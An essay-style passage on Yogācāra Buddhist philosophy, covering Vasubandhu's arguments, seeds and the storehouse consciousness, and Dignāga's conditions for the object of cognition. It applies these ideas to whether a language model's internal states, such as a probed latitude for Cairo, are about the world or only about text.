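Logic textbooks usually treat arguments from ignorance as fallacies. In the 1950s, for example, Senator Joseph McCarthy treated people as communists because nobody had shown that they were not. But scientists argue in a similar way with good reason. Physicists once believed that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light, but gave up the idea after experiments that should have detected the aether found nothing.

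The difference is whether we should expect to find evidence if the thing exists. One Indian medical treatise lists eight reasons why people may fail to perceive something, including that it is too far away, too close or too subtle. The Nyāya philosopher Vātsyāyana held that failing to find a thing proves its absence only if we would inevitably have found it had it been there.

Dharmakīrti, who belonged to Vasubandhu's tradition, rejected the argument that something does not exist because perception, inference and scripture all fail to reveal it. Scripture teaches only what people need for a particular purpose, and things beyond our reach may exist without ever causing us to know of them. For example, someone may not perceive a fire burning behind a mountain. Kellner and Taber, who report this, suggest that Dharmakīrti may have had Vasubandhu's argument in mind.

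They defend the argument as an inference to the best explanation. On this view, the non-existence of external objects would best explain the lack of evidence for them, and we may presume that there are none without being certain. One can state the condition for this in terms of probability. Let *M* be the claim that external objects exist and *N* the finding that there is no evidence for them. Then *N* counts against *M* only if

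P(*N* | *M*) < P(*N* | not *M*),

that is, only if we would be less likely to come up empty-handed in a world with external objects than in a world without them. The aether meets this condition, because the experiments would probably have detected it.

We probably have some evidence for external objects. If they existed, we would expect experience to be orderly, shared and practically reliable, and it is. Vasubandhu replies that experience could have these features for other reasons, which makes the evidence inconclusive but does not eliminate it. Similarly, a wet street does not prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed it, but that possibility would be an odd reason to conclude that it has not rained.

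If seeds explain the order of experience just as well as external objects do, that order favours neither theory. Vasubandhu then needs the appeal to simplicity to get from "we need not believe in external objects" to "there are none".

The argument may also prove too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it seems to work equally well against the existence of other minds. We normally infer other people's thoughts from what they say and do, which requires perceiving their bodies. Vasubandhu can say that buddhas know other minds, but this gives the rest of us no evidence that other minds exist.

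Kellner and Taber may well be right about what Vasubandhu wanted to establish, and Hayes and Oetke about how much he did establish, because he could have intended a stronger conclusion than his arguments support.

### Phenomenological readings

Some scholars, including Dan Lusthaus (2002) and Jay Garfield (2015), think that both sides ask the wrong question. They interpret Yogācāra along the lines of Edmund Husserl's phenomenology, which describes how the world appears in first-person experience and sets aside the question of what exists. This reading is appealing because Yogācāra writers examine closely how experience comes to seem divided into a subject and its objects.

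Kellner and Taber find Lusthaus's position confusing. Lusthaus writes that Yogācāra does not deny chairs, colours and trees, but denies that they appear anywhere except in consciousness. This is hard to distinguish from idealism if a chair is nothing more than what appears. But if the denial is only about where chairs appear, it differs from idealism because it leaves open whether there are chairs that do not appear to anyone. Oetke's distinction would have helped clarify which reading is meant.

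*Is Yogācāra Phenomenology?* (Sharf, 2015) gives a more detailed criticism, based on the *Cheng weishi lun*, the text at the centre of Lusthaus's book. The Chinese pilgrim and translator Xuanzang compiled this text in the seventh century from Indian commentaries on Vasubandhu's *Thirty Verses*. The *Cheng weishi lun* lists five mental factors that accompany every moment of consciousness: contact, attention, feeling, conception and volition. They look like things anyone could notice by introspection.

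But the text reasons about what attention must be rather than describing what it is like. If attention turned the mind towards a new object, it would be absent whenever the mind stayed on the same one, and so could not accompany every moment. If it held the mind on one object, it would be the same as meditative concentration, and everyone would be meditating all the time. The text concludes that attention directs the mind and its accompanying factors towards a common object. Sharf adds that these factors also operate in the storehouse consciousness, where, according to the *Yogācārabhūmi*, even the wise cannot perceive them.

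Phenomenologists usually hold that an experience is aware of itself without any further act. The *Cheng weishi lun* distinguishes what appears, the seeing of it, the awareness of that seeing, and a further awareness of that awareness. It avoids an endless series of awarenesses by having the last two know each other. Sharf reads this as a scholastic theory of how cognition must work, not an attempt to describe experience. He allows that Dignāga and Dharmakīrti came closer to phenomenology. He also objects to Garfield's term "deep phenomenology", because he doubts that an analysis of what lies beneath experience should count as phenomenology.

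This is strong evidence against the idea that the *Cheng weishi lun* merely describes how things appear. It does not by itself show that the text is idealist, since a theory of hidden mental processes need not deny that matter exists. One passage that Sharf translates says that "there is no object realm apart from consciousness", but a follower of Oetke could still reply that "object" there means an object of cognition.

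### Whether the mind is ultimately real

Even if Vasubandhu denied matter, he may not have thought that mind is what ultimately exists. One reason to think so is the school's doctrine of three natures. Suppose I see a pot. The "imagined nature" of the experience is what I naively take it to be, a real pot and a separate, real self looking at it. Its "dependent nature" is the flow of causes and conditions from which it arises. Its "perfected nature" is the fact that this flow contains no such separate subject and object, so the perceiver is as much a construction as the pot.

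For this reason, Jonathan Gold hesitates to call Yogācāra ordinary idealism. He thinks mental terms come closest to describing ultimate reality but still fail to describe it as it is. He also argues that even if appearances have mental causes, it doesn't follow that those causes are more real. On an older interpretation, which Dasgupta and Chatterjee proposed in the twentieth century, ultimate reality is a single absolute mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this interpretation as refuted.

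Waldron (2024), in *Recovering Yogācāra from the Indo-Tibetan Tenet Systems*, goes further and blames the idealist reading on later Indian and Tibetan scholars, who sorted Buddhist teachings into fixed systems. He relies on verse 10 of the *Twenty Verses*, where Vasubandhu presents representation-only as a way of learning that phenomena have no nature of their own. Vasubandhu adds in his commentary that this does not mean they do not exist at all. Waldron thinks the central idea is dependent arising, the Buddhist principle that everything arises through conditions. A perception needs an object, a sense faculty and awareness, and none of these is more basic than the others. He suggests calling the school's view "cognitivism".

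Verse 10 is good evidence that Vasubandhu did not regard mind as an independent substance, but weak evidence that he accepted physical objects such as pots. Kellner and Taber take the verse to mean that things exist in an inexpressible way that only buddhas know, which is compatible with denying physical objects. Much of the disagreement disappears because Waldron is mainly attacking a claim about ultimate reality, while Kellner and Taber are defending one about matter.

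On a more radical reading, the representations themselves are illusory. In 2016 Garfield used a treatise on the three natures to argue that inner experience, too, only seems to exist. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier idealist reading of Vasubandhu, and the treatise may be by another author. Chaturvedi, in *Is the Mind a Magic Trick?*, therefore tests the idea on works that scholars attribute to Vasubandhu with more confidence, and on sixth-century commentaries by Sthiramati. He concludes that both authors seem to hold it. As he reads them, the mind uses language and concepts to fabricate the appearance of an inner self and its mental states, just as it fabricates the appearance of outer things. The *Thirty Verses* give this reading some support, because Vasubandhu warns there that someone who thinks "all this is only representation" is still placing an object before the mind.

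The idealist reading still has defenders. *The Problem of Yogācāra Idealism* (2023) points out that "idealism" is a label from Western philosophy with its own history. It favours the idealist interpretation because, it argues, essential features of Yogācāra match those of Neoplatonism, an ancient Greek tradition of metaphysics.

### The readings applied to a language model

These scholars were writing about human experience, and not all of their readings apply to a language model. Taken literally, the denial of matter would become the claim that the city of Cairo does not exist, which even the most severe critics of language models do not believe. Oetke's claim about the objects of cognition applies more easily. Someone can accept that Cairo exists and still hold that the model's internal state for Cairo is not about the city. This is a serious position, and Cairo's existence does not refute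 it.

The argument from ignorance does not apply to language models, because our evidence that Cairo exists does not come from the model. Vasubandhu's perceiver can check an experience only against other experiences. If she doubts that the pot she sees is there, she can touch it, but touching it is another experience. The Sautrāntikas likewise had to infer that ideas resemble their causes, but a researcher can measure how closely a model's activations match an atlas.

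A researcher can compare the activations with the atlas whether or not both are ultimately mental. A Yogācārin could object that the atlas, too, is only an appearance in the researcher's experience, but the atlas and the activations still appear there as separate things, which may agree or disagree. The comparison leaves Oetke's question open.

| Reading | Claim about human experience | Corresponding claim about a language model | Does it carry over? |
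|---|---|---|---|
| Sautrāntika theory | External things cause ideas that resemble them, and we infer the things from the ideas. | The world shaped the text, the text shaped the model's states, and those states resemble the world. | Yes, and researchers can measure the resemblance. |
| Representationalist | No external thing is an object of our experience, but there may be external things. | Cairo exists, but no state of the model is about it. | Yes. This is the main point in dispute. |
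| Idealist | There are no external objects. | There is no Cairo. | No. |
| Phenomenological | We should describe how things appear and set aside what exists. | We should describe how the model's states relate to one another and set aside what they match. | Only as a method, and without assuming that the model has experiences. |
| Dependent arising | Neither mind nor object exists independently of conditions. | A state has its content only through training, context and use. | Loosely. |
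| Illusionist | Inner representations only seem to exist. | The model has no representations, and researchers read them into its numbers. | Yes, as a doubt about what probes show. |

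## How stored impressions are said to produce an ordered world

Yogācāra uses the idea of seeds to explain why experience is orderly if no external objects produce it. An act or a perception leaves a seed in the storehouse consciousness, which holds the seed until conditions allow it to ripen. The seed then produces a new experience, and the person's reaction to that experience leaves further seeds.

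The theory grew largely out of problems that all Buddhists faced. Buddhists deny that a person has a lasting self, and many hold that every mental event lasts only an instant. Suppose a man steals a coat and suffers for it in a later life. By then nothing remains of the thought that moved him to steal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Yogācāra, the school answers that the theft left a disposition in the storehouse, which continues from one life to the next. To show that the storehouse is not a permanent self, Yogācāra works compare it to a river, which flows continuously although its water is always changing.

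Yogācārins had several arguments that ordinary conscious thoughts could not store the seeds of later ones. A kind thought can come immediately after a cruel one. They held that thoughts so unlike each other cannot produce one another, so something morally neutral must hold the seeds of both. They also pointed to a deep state of meditation in which all conscious mental activity stops. The meditator survives it and later starts thinking again, so the seeds of those later thoughts must have been somewhere in the meantime. Schmithausen suggests that the idea of the storehouse began with this puzzle.

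These are reasonable arguments that something persists beneath conscious thought, but a modern reader would say that it is the brain. In the early texts, the storehouse does not replace matter. The *Yogācārabhūmi* describes it as working together with a physical body and remaining hidden in the sense faculties during deep meditation. One can therefore accept seeds and a storehouse and still believe in an external world. Seeds replace external causes only if a Yogācārin also claims that they can produce the perception of a village when no village is there.

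### The imprint of language

Seeds come from good and bad deeds, and also from habits of naming and sorting things. A child who has often heard people call a certain kind of animal a dog will later see a shape at dusk as a dog, without first noticing the shape and then choosing a word for it. Yogācārins use the term *vāsanā* (imprint) for the trace that such habits leave.

*Conceptualization and 'World-Making'* (Wang, 2022) describes how this idea developed. In an early Buddhist discourse, seeing begins with the eye and a visible form, followed by contact, feeling, perception and examination. The mind forms concepts only after these steps, elaborating on what it has already perceived. Translators call this process conceptual proliferation (*prapañca*).

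According to the *Saṃdhinirmocana*, a Yogācāra scripture, the mind that contains all the seeds depends, as a new life starts, on both the bodily sense faculties and the imprint of the everyday use of appearances, names and concepts. A passage in the *Yogācārabhūmi* compares the storehouse's awareness of the surrounding world to the light of a lamp, which depends on the wick and fat inside it.

Wang concludes that the imprint and the seeds are the same thing, partly because the *Cheng weishi lun* defines seeds as the imprint of appearances, names and concepts. If so, language helps to produce the world people perceive, as well as label it. But "language" may be too narrow a word, because infants and animals avoid walking into rocks without having names for them. The idea of the imprint is more plausible if it includes wordless habits of telling things apart, and the definition allows for this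 because names are only one item in it.

### Common seeds

If each person's experience grows from their own seeds, Yogācāra thinkers need to explain why people on a riverbank all see the same river. They say that some of these people's seeds are alike because the people have acted together and had similar experiences over countless past lives. Their experiences match in the way that two copies of a recording play the same song in separate rooms. Asaṅga writes in his *Summary of the Great Vehicle* that the common aspect of the storehouse consists of the seeds of the surrounding world.

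Building on a suggestion by Waldron, Wang hypothesizes that people who talk to one another pick up similar concepts, act on them in similar ways and so acquire similar karma, which produces a shared world. Wang adds that this may explain why beings in other realms of rebirth experience a different world. The hypothesis explains how people classify a mountain better than it explains the mountain's shape, because two people with no language in common will still draw the same outline. Even a dog will walk around the same boulder that a person would. Ismailov (2025), in *Rethinking AI Subjectivity Through Yogācāra Philosophy*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, notes that the human and animal worlds overlap significantly.

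New discoveries are a harder case. Suppose two crews, unknown to each other, land on an unvisited island and draw the same coastline. A realist says that both crews copied the coast, while a Yogācārin has to say that everyone aboard carried matching seeds for every bay and headland. A past without a beginning leaves plenty of time for such seeds to form, but nobody can find out which seeds people carry until they have the experience. The theory is therefore compatible with any amount of agreement, including none, which makes it hard to refute but also a weaker explanation than the realist's.

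### Published comparisons with language models

The storehouse can be compared to a language model because both hold dispositions left by past activity. Douglas Duckworth, a professor of religion at Temple University, makes this comparison in his October 2025 essay for The Immanent Frame. He thinks language models play a role "akin to the foundational consciousness", his term for the storehouse, because they contain and reinforce patterns from past actions. People shape the models and are then shaped by their output. Duckworth is mainly concerned with values, and he warns against treating a model's output as neutral because human interests determine what counts as data. His claim is about the place of models in human culture and does not require a model to have a mind.

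Duckworth's earlier essay, *A Buddhist Contribution to Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), discusses the idea that if there is no sharp line between mind and matter, one could easily conclude that everything is conscious, even a thermometer. But in that case, being conscious would not distinguish language models from anything else.

*Yogācāra Philosophy and Technology*, a paper for the American Academy of Religion's June 2026 online meeting, treats Yogācāra as a set of conceptual tools rather than a doctrine about what exists. It describes advanced AI systems as "stratified architectures of patterned activation" and denies that they are emerging subjects. It distinguishes functional recursion from reflexive appropriation. A process is recursive if its results feed back into it, as when each word a model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Appropriation means taking the process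 to be oneself. Yogācārins attribute this to a further level of mind, the "defiled mind", which mistakes the storehouse for a self. The distinction is useful because a system can plainly have recursion without appropriation.

Ismailov argues that AI systems plant no seeds. Karma begins with an intention and ends with a result that the agent undergoes, such as suffering or rebirth. Justin Brody, another writer on Buddhism and AI, has suggested that patterns in a computation might count as intentions in an everyday sense. Ismailov replies that this would still not be karma, because nothing the program does comes back to it as reward or punishment. A model acquires human categories and biases, but only because its training data reflects people's habits. Ismailov still grants generative AI a thin, functional kind of subjectivity, but leaves open whether there is anything it is like to be such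 a system.

People write from a point of view, so their text carries a model of the self along with a model of the world. Chin Keong Ang argues that no current training method separates the two, and compares this to Yogācāra, which holds that people experience a world and a self together. Whether the two are inseparable in text is an empirical question that this resemblance cannot settle.

### From text to output

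The parallel fails differently at each stage of a model's history. At the first stage, a person's seeds come from that person's own acts and perceptions and have their results in the same stream of mind, whereas a model's training text records what other people did, saw or made up. *The Xeno Sutra* (2025), a study of a Buddhist-style scripture written by a language model, points out that a model does not select or prioritise what it learns from. A person does choose some of the acts that leave seeds, such as stealing a coat.

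Training a language model is the closest match to storing impressions as seeds. Training changes the network's parameters (also called weights) without necessarily storing a copy of the sentence that led to the change. A seed is likewise a disposition rather than a recording. But seeds have no target, whereas training corrects the network toward the token that actually came next. A bad habit keeps producing its effects until an opposing state of mind, cultivated on the path to liberation, counteracts its seed.

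Like the storehouse, a model's trained weights hold a vast number of dispositions, few of which matter at any given moment. But the storehouse is itself a form of consciousness. Buddhists generally define consciousness as the cognition of an object, and Yogācārins held that the storehouse dimly perceives the body and the surrounding world at all times, even in deep sleep. The weights are a file of numbers, and nothing happens in the file when the program is not running.

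A language model needs input text, such as "Once upon a time", an example from *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024). To predict the next word, the model computes activations. These are closer to a ripened experience than the output word is, because they are the momentary states that the dispositions in the weights produce. But the activations also depend on the user's words, which come from outside the model. On the idealist reading, the perception of a village does not depend in this way on a village outside the mind. The nearest equivalent to the user's words is the direct influence of one mind on another, which Vasubandhu used to explain how a teacher affects a pupil.

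A ripened experience leaves new seeds, but a language model's cycle stops after the output because ordinary use, called inference, doesn't change the weights. Each new token affects what follows in the same conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Something like the full cycle occurs only if developers train a later model on the output, either because they collected it or because people posted it online. Duckworth is right that people and models shape each other, but this happens across society and successive models, not inside a single model as it runs.

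### Where the text came from

The most important difference between the cases is where the stored material originated. On the idealist reading, the seeds of an experience of an elephant come from earlier experiences, in a series without a beginning. The exception is some "uncontaminated" seeds that have always existed, but these do not explain experiences of elephants. Yoshimura (吉村, 2006), in *唯識学派における種子説の解釈について*, explains that the account of seeds in the *Cheng weishi lun* was mainly meant to prove that uncontaminated seeds exist, including the ones that have always existed. Chinese Yogācārins used uncontaminated seeds to explain why beings differ in their religious capacity.

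An endless series may not explain enough. The philosopher Leibniz imagined a geometry book copied from an earlier copy, which was copied from an earlier one, and so on forever. We could explain each copy by the copy before it and still not know why there are any books of geometry. Similarly, seeds may explain each experience of an elephant without explaining why the series has elephants in it. The theory of seeds therefore gives the idealist no clear advantage in explaining the order of experience. This does not refute idealism, because the realist's explanations also come to an end, in a physical world whose existence nobody has explained.

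With a language model, we know roughly how the series began. Someone standing in Cairo can find the city's latitude by measuring the height of the Pole Star, which is about 30 degrees above the horizon. People made such measurements, mapmakers used them, other writers repeated the figures, and some of that writing eventually became training text. If Cairo were ten degrees further north, they would have measured and recorded a different angle. In *LLMs learn the shadow of the world through language*, Fleuret (2026) writes that an LLM's "world model is the shadow of its language", whereas human language is the shadow of a world model that people do not get from language.

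The Nyāya reply is that dreams borrow from waking life. Vasubandhu could answer that the waking experience may itself have been only a representation. Someone who thinks a model has to do with nothing but text cannot answer in the same way, because they would have to say that the text about Cairo came only from earlier text, which is false. Even an idealist about human experience should accept this. If the observer's view of the Pole Star was only a representation, it was still a perception and not a sentence, and it occurred outside the model.

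The Nyāya reply is therefore much stronger for models than for minds, but it concerns where the order came from and does not make the order better evidence of a real world. A novelist could invent a country, give its towns consistent coordinates and write enough about it for a model to learn a map as orderly as its map of Egypt. We can tell which map shows a real place because we know, independently of the model, how the texts came to be written. Developers also train models partly on text that other models wrote. This adds steps between the world and the model and can introduce errors, but the process still begins with people who had seen something other than text.

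Even so, a causal chain from Cairo is not enough for a model's state to be about Cairo, because the same chain runs through printing presses and web servers, which the state is not about.

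## What makes an internal state about something outside

Dignāga faced the same problem with perception, since many things help to cause a cognition and only one of them is its object. When someone looks at a pot, the pot and the eye both help to produce the experience, yet the person sees the pot and not the eye. In the *Investigation of the Percept* (*Ālambanaparīkṣā*) he therefore sets two conditions for the object of a cognition:

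- Cause: the object must help to produce the cognition.
- Form: the object must have the form that the cognition presents.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Yogācāra explains, without the form condition we could not tell the object from other causes, such as the sense organs.

Lin (2009), in *Object of Cognition in Dignāga's Ālambanaparīkṣāvṛtti*, compares two Chinese translations that treat the conditions differently. Xuanzang's version of 657 separately requires that a real thing support the cognition and that the cognition carry that thing's image. Paramārtha's version, from about a century earlier, combines the conditions, so that the cognition takes on the form of the real thing. Xuanzang also applies the argument only to the five senses, while Paramārtha includes the mind, which can think of things that are not in view. Paramārtha's broader scope suits language models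 better, since a model that receives the name "Cairo" is more like someone thinking of the city than someone looking at it.

### Dignāga's argument for an internal object

Dignāga's Buddhist opponents held that a pot is a collection of atoms and that only the atoms are ultimately real. A single atom can help cause a perception, but the experience of seeing a pot doesn't present an atom, so the atom fails the form condition, just as the eye does. The whole collection has the right form, but by the opponents' own account it is not real, and unreal things cannot cause anything, so it fails the cause condition. Dignāga compares the collection to the second moon that someone with defective eyesight sees.

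Some realists argued that atoms both cause a perception and give it its form. They said that every atom has several aspects, one of which is a combined form that produces the image of a pot. Dignāga replied that the atoms of a pot and the atoms of a cup are exactly alike, all minute spheres, so they should produce the same perception. Sastri's *Alambanapariksa* (1942) translates this exchange, along with parts of a later commentary by Vinītadeva. Vinītadeva says that the pot's larger number of atoms would explain why one vessel looks larger than another, but not why one looks like a pot and the other like a cup.

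An obvious answer is that the atoms are arranged differently. Dignāga agrees that a pot and a cup have different shapes, but he says shape belongs to the collection, which is not ultimately real. If someone took away the atoms one by one, the perception of a pot would vanish, whereas he thinks a real thing, such as a colour, would still produce its own perception. A reader who believes arrangements are real can reject this step. Bricks arranged as a wall can hold up a roof that the same bricks in a heap could not. If arrangements have effects, a pot can satisfy both conditions.

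Dignāga concludes instead that the object is a form inside the cognition that only looks external. This easily satisfies the form condition because, as Finnigan notes, the form resembles itself. The cause condition is harder to satisfy, since it is odd to say that part of a cognition produces that cognition. Vinītadeva's opponent says that one might as well claim the two horns of an ox produce each other.

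Dignāga's first answer is that the cognition occurs when the form is present and not when it is absent, which logicians accepted as the mark of a cause. This is weak, because an ox's two horns are also present or absent together, yet neither causes the other. His second answer is that an earlier cognition with the same form left a force in the storehouse consciousness, and this force later produced the present cognition. This answer is better because the cause and the effect are separate events.

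Vinītadeva's opponent then asks why the object should be the earlier form rather than the force, which is the nearer cause. Vinītadeva answers that the force produces this perception only because the earlier form shaped it. A similar question arises for a language model. Its weights are a nearer cause of its states than the text is, and the text is a nearer cause than the city.

If the object of a cognition is its own internal form, as Dignāga concludes, the cognition can never be wrong about its object. We can explain error only if the cognition can be wrong about something beyond that form.

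### Immediate and remote objects

The *Cheng weishi lun* keeps the internal form but allows for a second object behind it. As Li (2019) translates the definitions in *Through the Mirror*, an immediate object is not separate from the consciousness that perceives it. A remote object is separate, but serves as an original that gives rise to an image inside the consciousness, which the consciousness then perceives. Every consciousness has an immediate object, but some have no remote one.

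The text uses the distinction to explain how one mind can know another. It compares consciousness to a mirror in which things outside seem to appear, and says that consciousness does not grasp another mind as a hand grasps an object, or light it up as the sun does.

This allows a state to be wrong about its remote object. The "defiled mind" has the storehouse as its remote object, but it forms an image of the storehouse and takes that image for a real self, so it is wrong about something that exists. Similarly, a model that puts Cairo at 40 degrees north is wrong about a real city. Schmithausen (2005), in *On the Problem of the External World*, observes that purely invented concepts, such as the "primary matter" of the Hindu Sāṅkhya school, seem to have no remote object. A model that gives a latitude for Atlantis is likewise not wrong about any real city.

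A remote object need not be material. Lusthaus took one passage of the *Cheng weishi lun* to allow for matter that exists independently of mind. Schmithausen replied that "external" there means outside the particular consciousness concerned, so an external object can still be inside some mind. For example, the remote object of visual consciousness can be an image in the same person's storehouse consciousness. On the view the tradition treats as authoritative, the storehouse's own image of the earth depends on the images in other beings' minds.

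### The conditions applied to Cairo

For a language model, the counterpart of the immediate object is the form that a researcher decodes from the activations, such as a latitude of about 30 degrees for Cairo. A follower of the *Cheng weishi lun* would trace this form back only to the thoughts of the people who wrote about Cairo, while a realist would trace it further, to the city itself.

Text is the immediate cause of the state. The word "Cairo" in the prompt starts the computation, and the training text shaped the weights that carry it out. The city is a remote cause, because it affected the people who wrote the text. Web servers are also among the causes, but a server in Oregon, at about 45 degrees north, does not have the form that the probe decodes, while the city does. The form condition therefore rules out most of the causal chain, and the cause condition rules out accidental matches,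 such as the remote asteroids in Williams's frog example.

The pattern in how people use place names is the one remaining alternative to the city as what the internal state is about. Dignāga's argument against collections might seem to exclude it. Single sentences correspond to his atoms, since each changes the weights a little but none has the form of a map. The pattern across all the sentences has that form, but it is nothing more than the sentences, so on his argument it can't be a cause.

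This argument would exclude too much. A city is also a collection, and so is the decoded latitude, which is a pattern across thousands of numbers. If collections had no effects, it would make no sense to change that pattern and look for a change in the model's answers. It is better to accept that collections and arrangements can be causes, in which case the city and the pattern in the text both satisfy Dignāga's conditions.

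The decoded state alone cannot show whether it is about the world or only about the text. Vinītadeva makes a similar point about the sense organs, which we know only from their effects. We can infer from smoke that there is a fire, but not whether grass or leaves are burning.

### Whether linguistic form is enough

Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that linguistic form alone gives no meaning. They defined meaning as a relation between the form of an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language.

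In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, but it never sees anything on the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. It can manage small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

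The best objection is that the argument combines a prediction with a definition, and the evidence is against the prediction. Bender and Koller said that a system of this kind would have to memorise infinitely many stimulus-response pairs to cope with unfamiliar messages. Yetman cites experiments in which models cope without having memorised the answers.

In one of them, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a text-trained model sixty examples that paired the numerical code for a colour with its name, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. They also rotated the whole system, so that every code went with a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. These pairings were very unlikely to be in the model's training text, yet it scored 36 per cent. When they shuffled the names at random,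 which destroyed the relations, it scored 13 per cent.

Bender and Koller can give up the prediction, keep the definition, and reply that a system might give excellent advice about bears and still have no connection between the word "bear" and the animal. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why text could not provide the connection. The text about Cairo goes back to people who had dealings with the city, and "form alone" describes what reaches the model without describing how it was produced.

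### Reference through the history of use

According to externalist theories of reference, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the example of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The only thing many people have heard about Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which is false because Richard Dedekind discovered them earlier. These people still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they got it through a chain of speakers that goes back to people who knew him.

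Mandelkern and Linzen extend this idea to language models in their reply to Bender and Koller. If they are right, a model can refer to Cairo even if much of its output about the city is false.

The most serious objection is that the chain might break at language models if they have no intentions. Kripke held that each new user of a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to talk about the emperor.

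Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest a way to reply in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They think externalist theories have been tied too closely to human psychology, and that we should ask what could serve the same purpose in an AI system. The intention in Kripke's account excludes cases like the aardvark, where someone gives an existing name to something new. Training a model to continue other people's use of "Cairo" could also exclude such cases, since nothing in the training gives the name a new referent.

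That is a reasonable argument that the words a model prints refer to things, but it gives less support to the same claim about the model's internal states. The word "Cairo" in a printed railway timetable refers to the city, although nothing in the timetable works out where Cairo is. The model's words could inherit their reference in the same way, even if its activations were about nothing, or only about text.

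The philosopher Gareth Evans offered a version of the theory that applies more easily to internal states. He noticed that tracing a name back through its history of use can identify the wrong thing. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and came to mean the island through a misunderstanding. Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. On this view, what the model's Cairo state is about depends on where most of its information comes from. The latitude comes from the city, and the text only passed it on. But the same state may also record that "Cairo" often follows "flights to", which is information about how people write. If a state contains a lot of both, Evans's test may have no clear answer.

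### Meaning from internal relations

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that the meaning of a concept comes largely from its role among other concepts. To know what a postage stamp is, one needs to know how it relates to letters, payment and the post. A language model could have meanings in this sense if its internal states stand in the right relations to one another. Piantadosi and Hill add that we have to examine the states to find out whether they do, because we cannot determine this from the training data or the training objective.

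If relations are also supposed to determine what a state refers to, the theory faces an objection that the mathematician Max Newman made in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, and Newman replied that any collection with enough members has any structure you like.

Suppose that the probe gives a model's state for Cairo a higher value than its state for Khartoum, and its state for Khartoum a higher value than its state for Kampala. The cities do lie in that order from north to south. Now pair the three states with three teacups, in any way at all. Let *R* be the relation "has a higher value than" among the states, and let *f*(*x*) be the cup paired with state *x*. We can define a relation among the cups:

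*R*\* = {(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) : *x* *R* *y*}.

Each cup is paired with a state, and one cup bears *R*\* to another exactly when its state has the higher value. The cups then have the same structure as the states, and the procedure works just as well for 39,585 places and 39,585 cups. Structure therefore gives us no reason to say that the states are about cities rather than cups.

The usual reply is that *R*\* is an artificial relation, made up by copying the states, whereas "is north of" is a real relation that already existed. If only real relations count, an accidental match becomes unlikely as the number of objects grows. The weights of three cups may happen to fall in the right order, but nobody will find tens of thousands of cups whose weights and heights reproduce a map of the world. Dignāga's cause condition rules out the cups more directly, because they had no part in producing the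 states.

Both replies rule out teacups as what the states are about, but neither rules out the pattern in the text. That pattern is real, has much the same structure as the map, and helped to produce the states. Newman's objection is therefore more of a threat when the rival is the text than in its general form.

In the colour experiment, the model did as well with the rotated colours as with the ordinary ones, so it was using the relations between colours. Those relations were the same in both versions, so the model could learn which name went with which code only from the sixty labelled examples. Such labels may not tie a model's states to the world, because they were also text and connected words with numbers rather than with anything a person could see.

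Piantadosi and Hill reply more simply that they were not offering a theory of reference. Words such as "justice" and "therefore" have meanings without referring to any object, and a state's internal role may be an important part of its meaning even if something else determines what it refers to. This is convincing, but it doesn't answer the question about Cairo.

### What a state carries and what the model uses

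Yetman (2025) asks the more basic question of when a state represents anything at all. He proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in matters to do with the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour. Behaviour is robust when small changes in the circumstances do not upset it.

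"Information" here has an exact meaning. The entropy *H*(*X*) of a quantity *X* measures how uncertain its value is, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) measures how uncertain it remains once we know *Y*. The information that *Y* carries about *X* is the difference:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*).

Suppose a place is equally likely to lie in any of four bands of latitude, so the uncertainty is two bits. If the model's state narrows the choice to two bands, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the state carries one bit of information about the latitude.

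Yetman, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, says that information can come from a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire, or from a match in structure, as between a map and the area it shows. These correspond roughly to Dignāga's cause and form, but Dignāga requires both.

The conditions about use are necessary because almost everything carries information about something. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but someone who uses it to find a street isn't doing anything related to ink, so for that person the map represents streets. These conditions sensibly exclude the web servers, but they don't separate Cairo from the text about Cairo, because a state can carry information about both, and answering a question about the city's climate is behaviour related to both. Yetman can remain neutral because the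 feature in his definition may be part of the environment or part of the system's input.

Jacqueline Harding, whose account is close to Yetman's, adds a condition that might help, which is that a state could at least in principle misrepresent. Yetman leaves this out because a bad map can still be useful, for instance to a driver who uses only the highways, if it shows those correctly. That is a good reason not to expect accuracy, but the possibility of error matters when a state could be about either of two things, as in the example of Poland's capital. A theory of content has to specify whether the city or the text makes the state correct or incorrect.

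### The function of tracking the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the standard of correctness in a state's function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped animals survive and so explains why they have hearts. In the same way, a state has the function of tracking Cairo's position if it carries information about that position and training favoured it for doing so. The state misrepresents Cairo's position when it fails to perform that function.

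They rely mainly on the later stage of training, in which people judge answers. Suppose a model's answer places Cairo south of Khartoum, and a grader marks it down because it is false. The cities' actual locations then lead training to favour states that put them in the right order.

One can object that training follows the grader's verdict even when the grader is mistaken. If every grader believed that Cairo was south of Khartoum, the model would learn that, so perhaps the function of its states is to match the graders' opinions. A similar problem arises with frogs, which snap at any small dark thing that moves. Philosophers have long discussed whether the state that makes a frog snap is about flies or about small dark things. A common answer is flies, or at least food, because snapping helped frogs survive only when what they caught was food.

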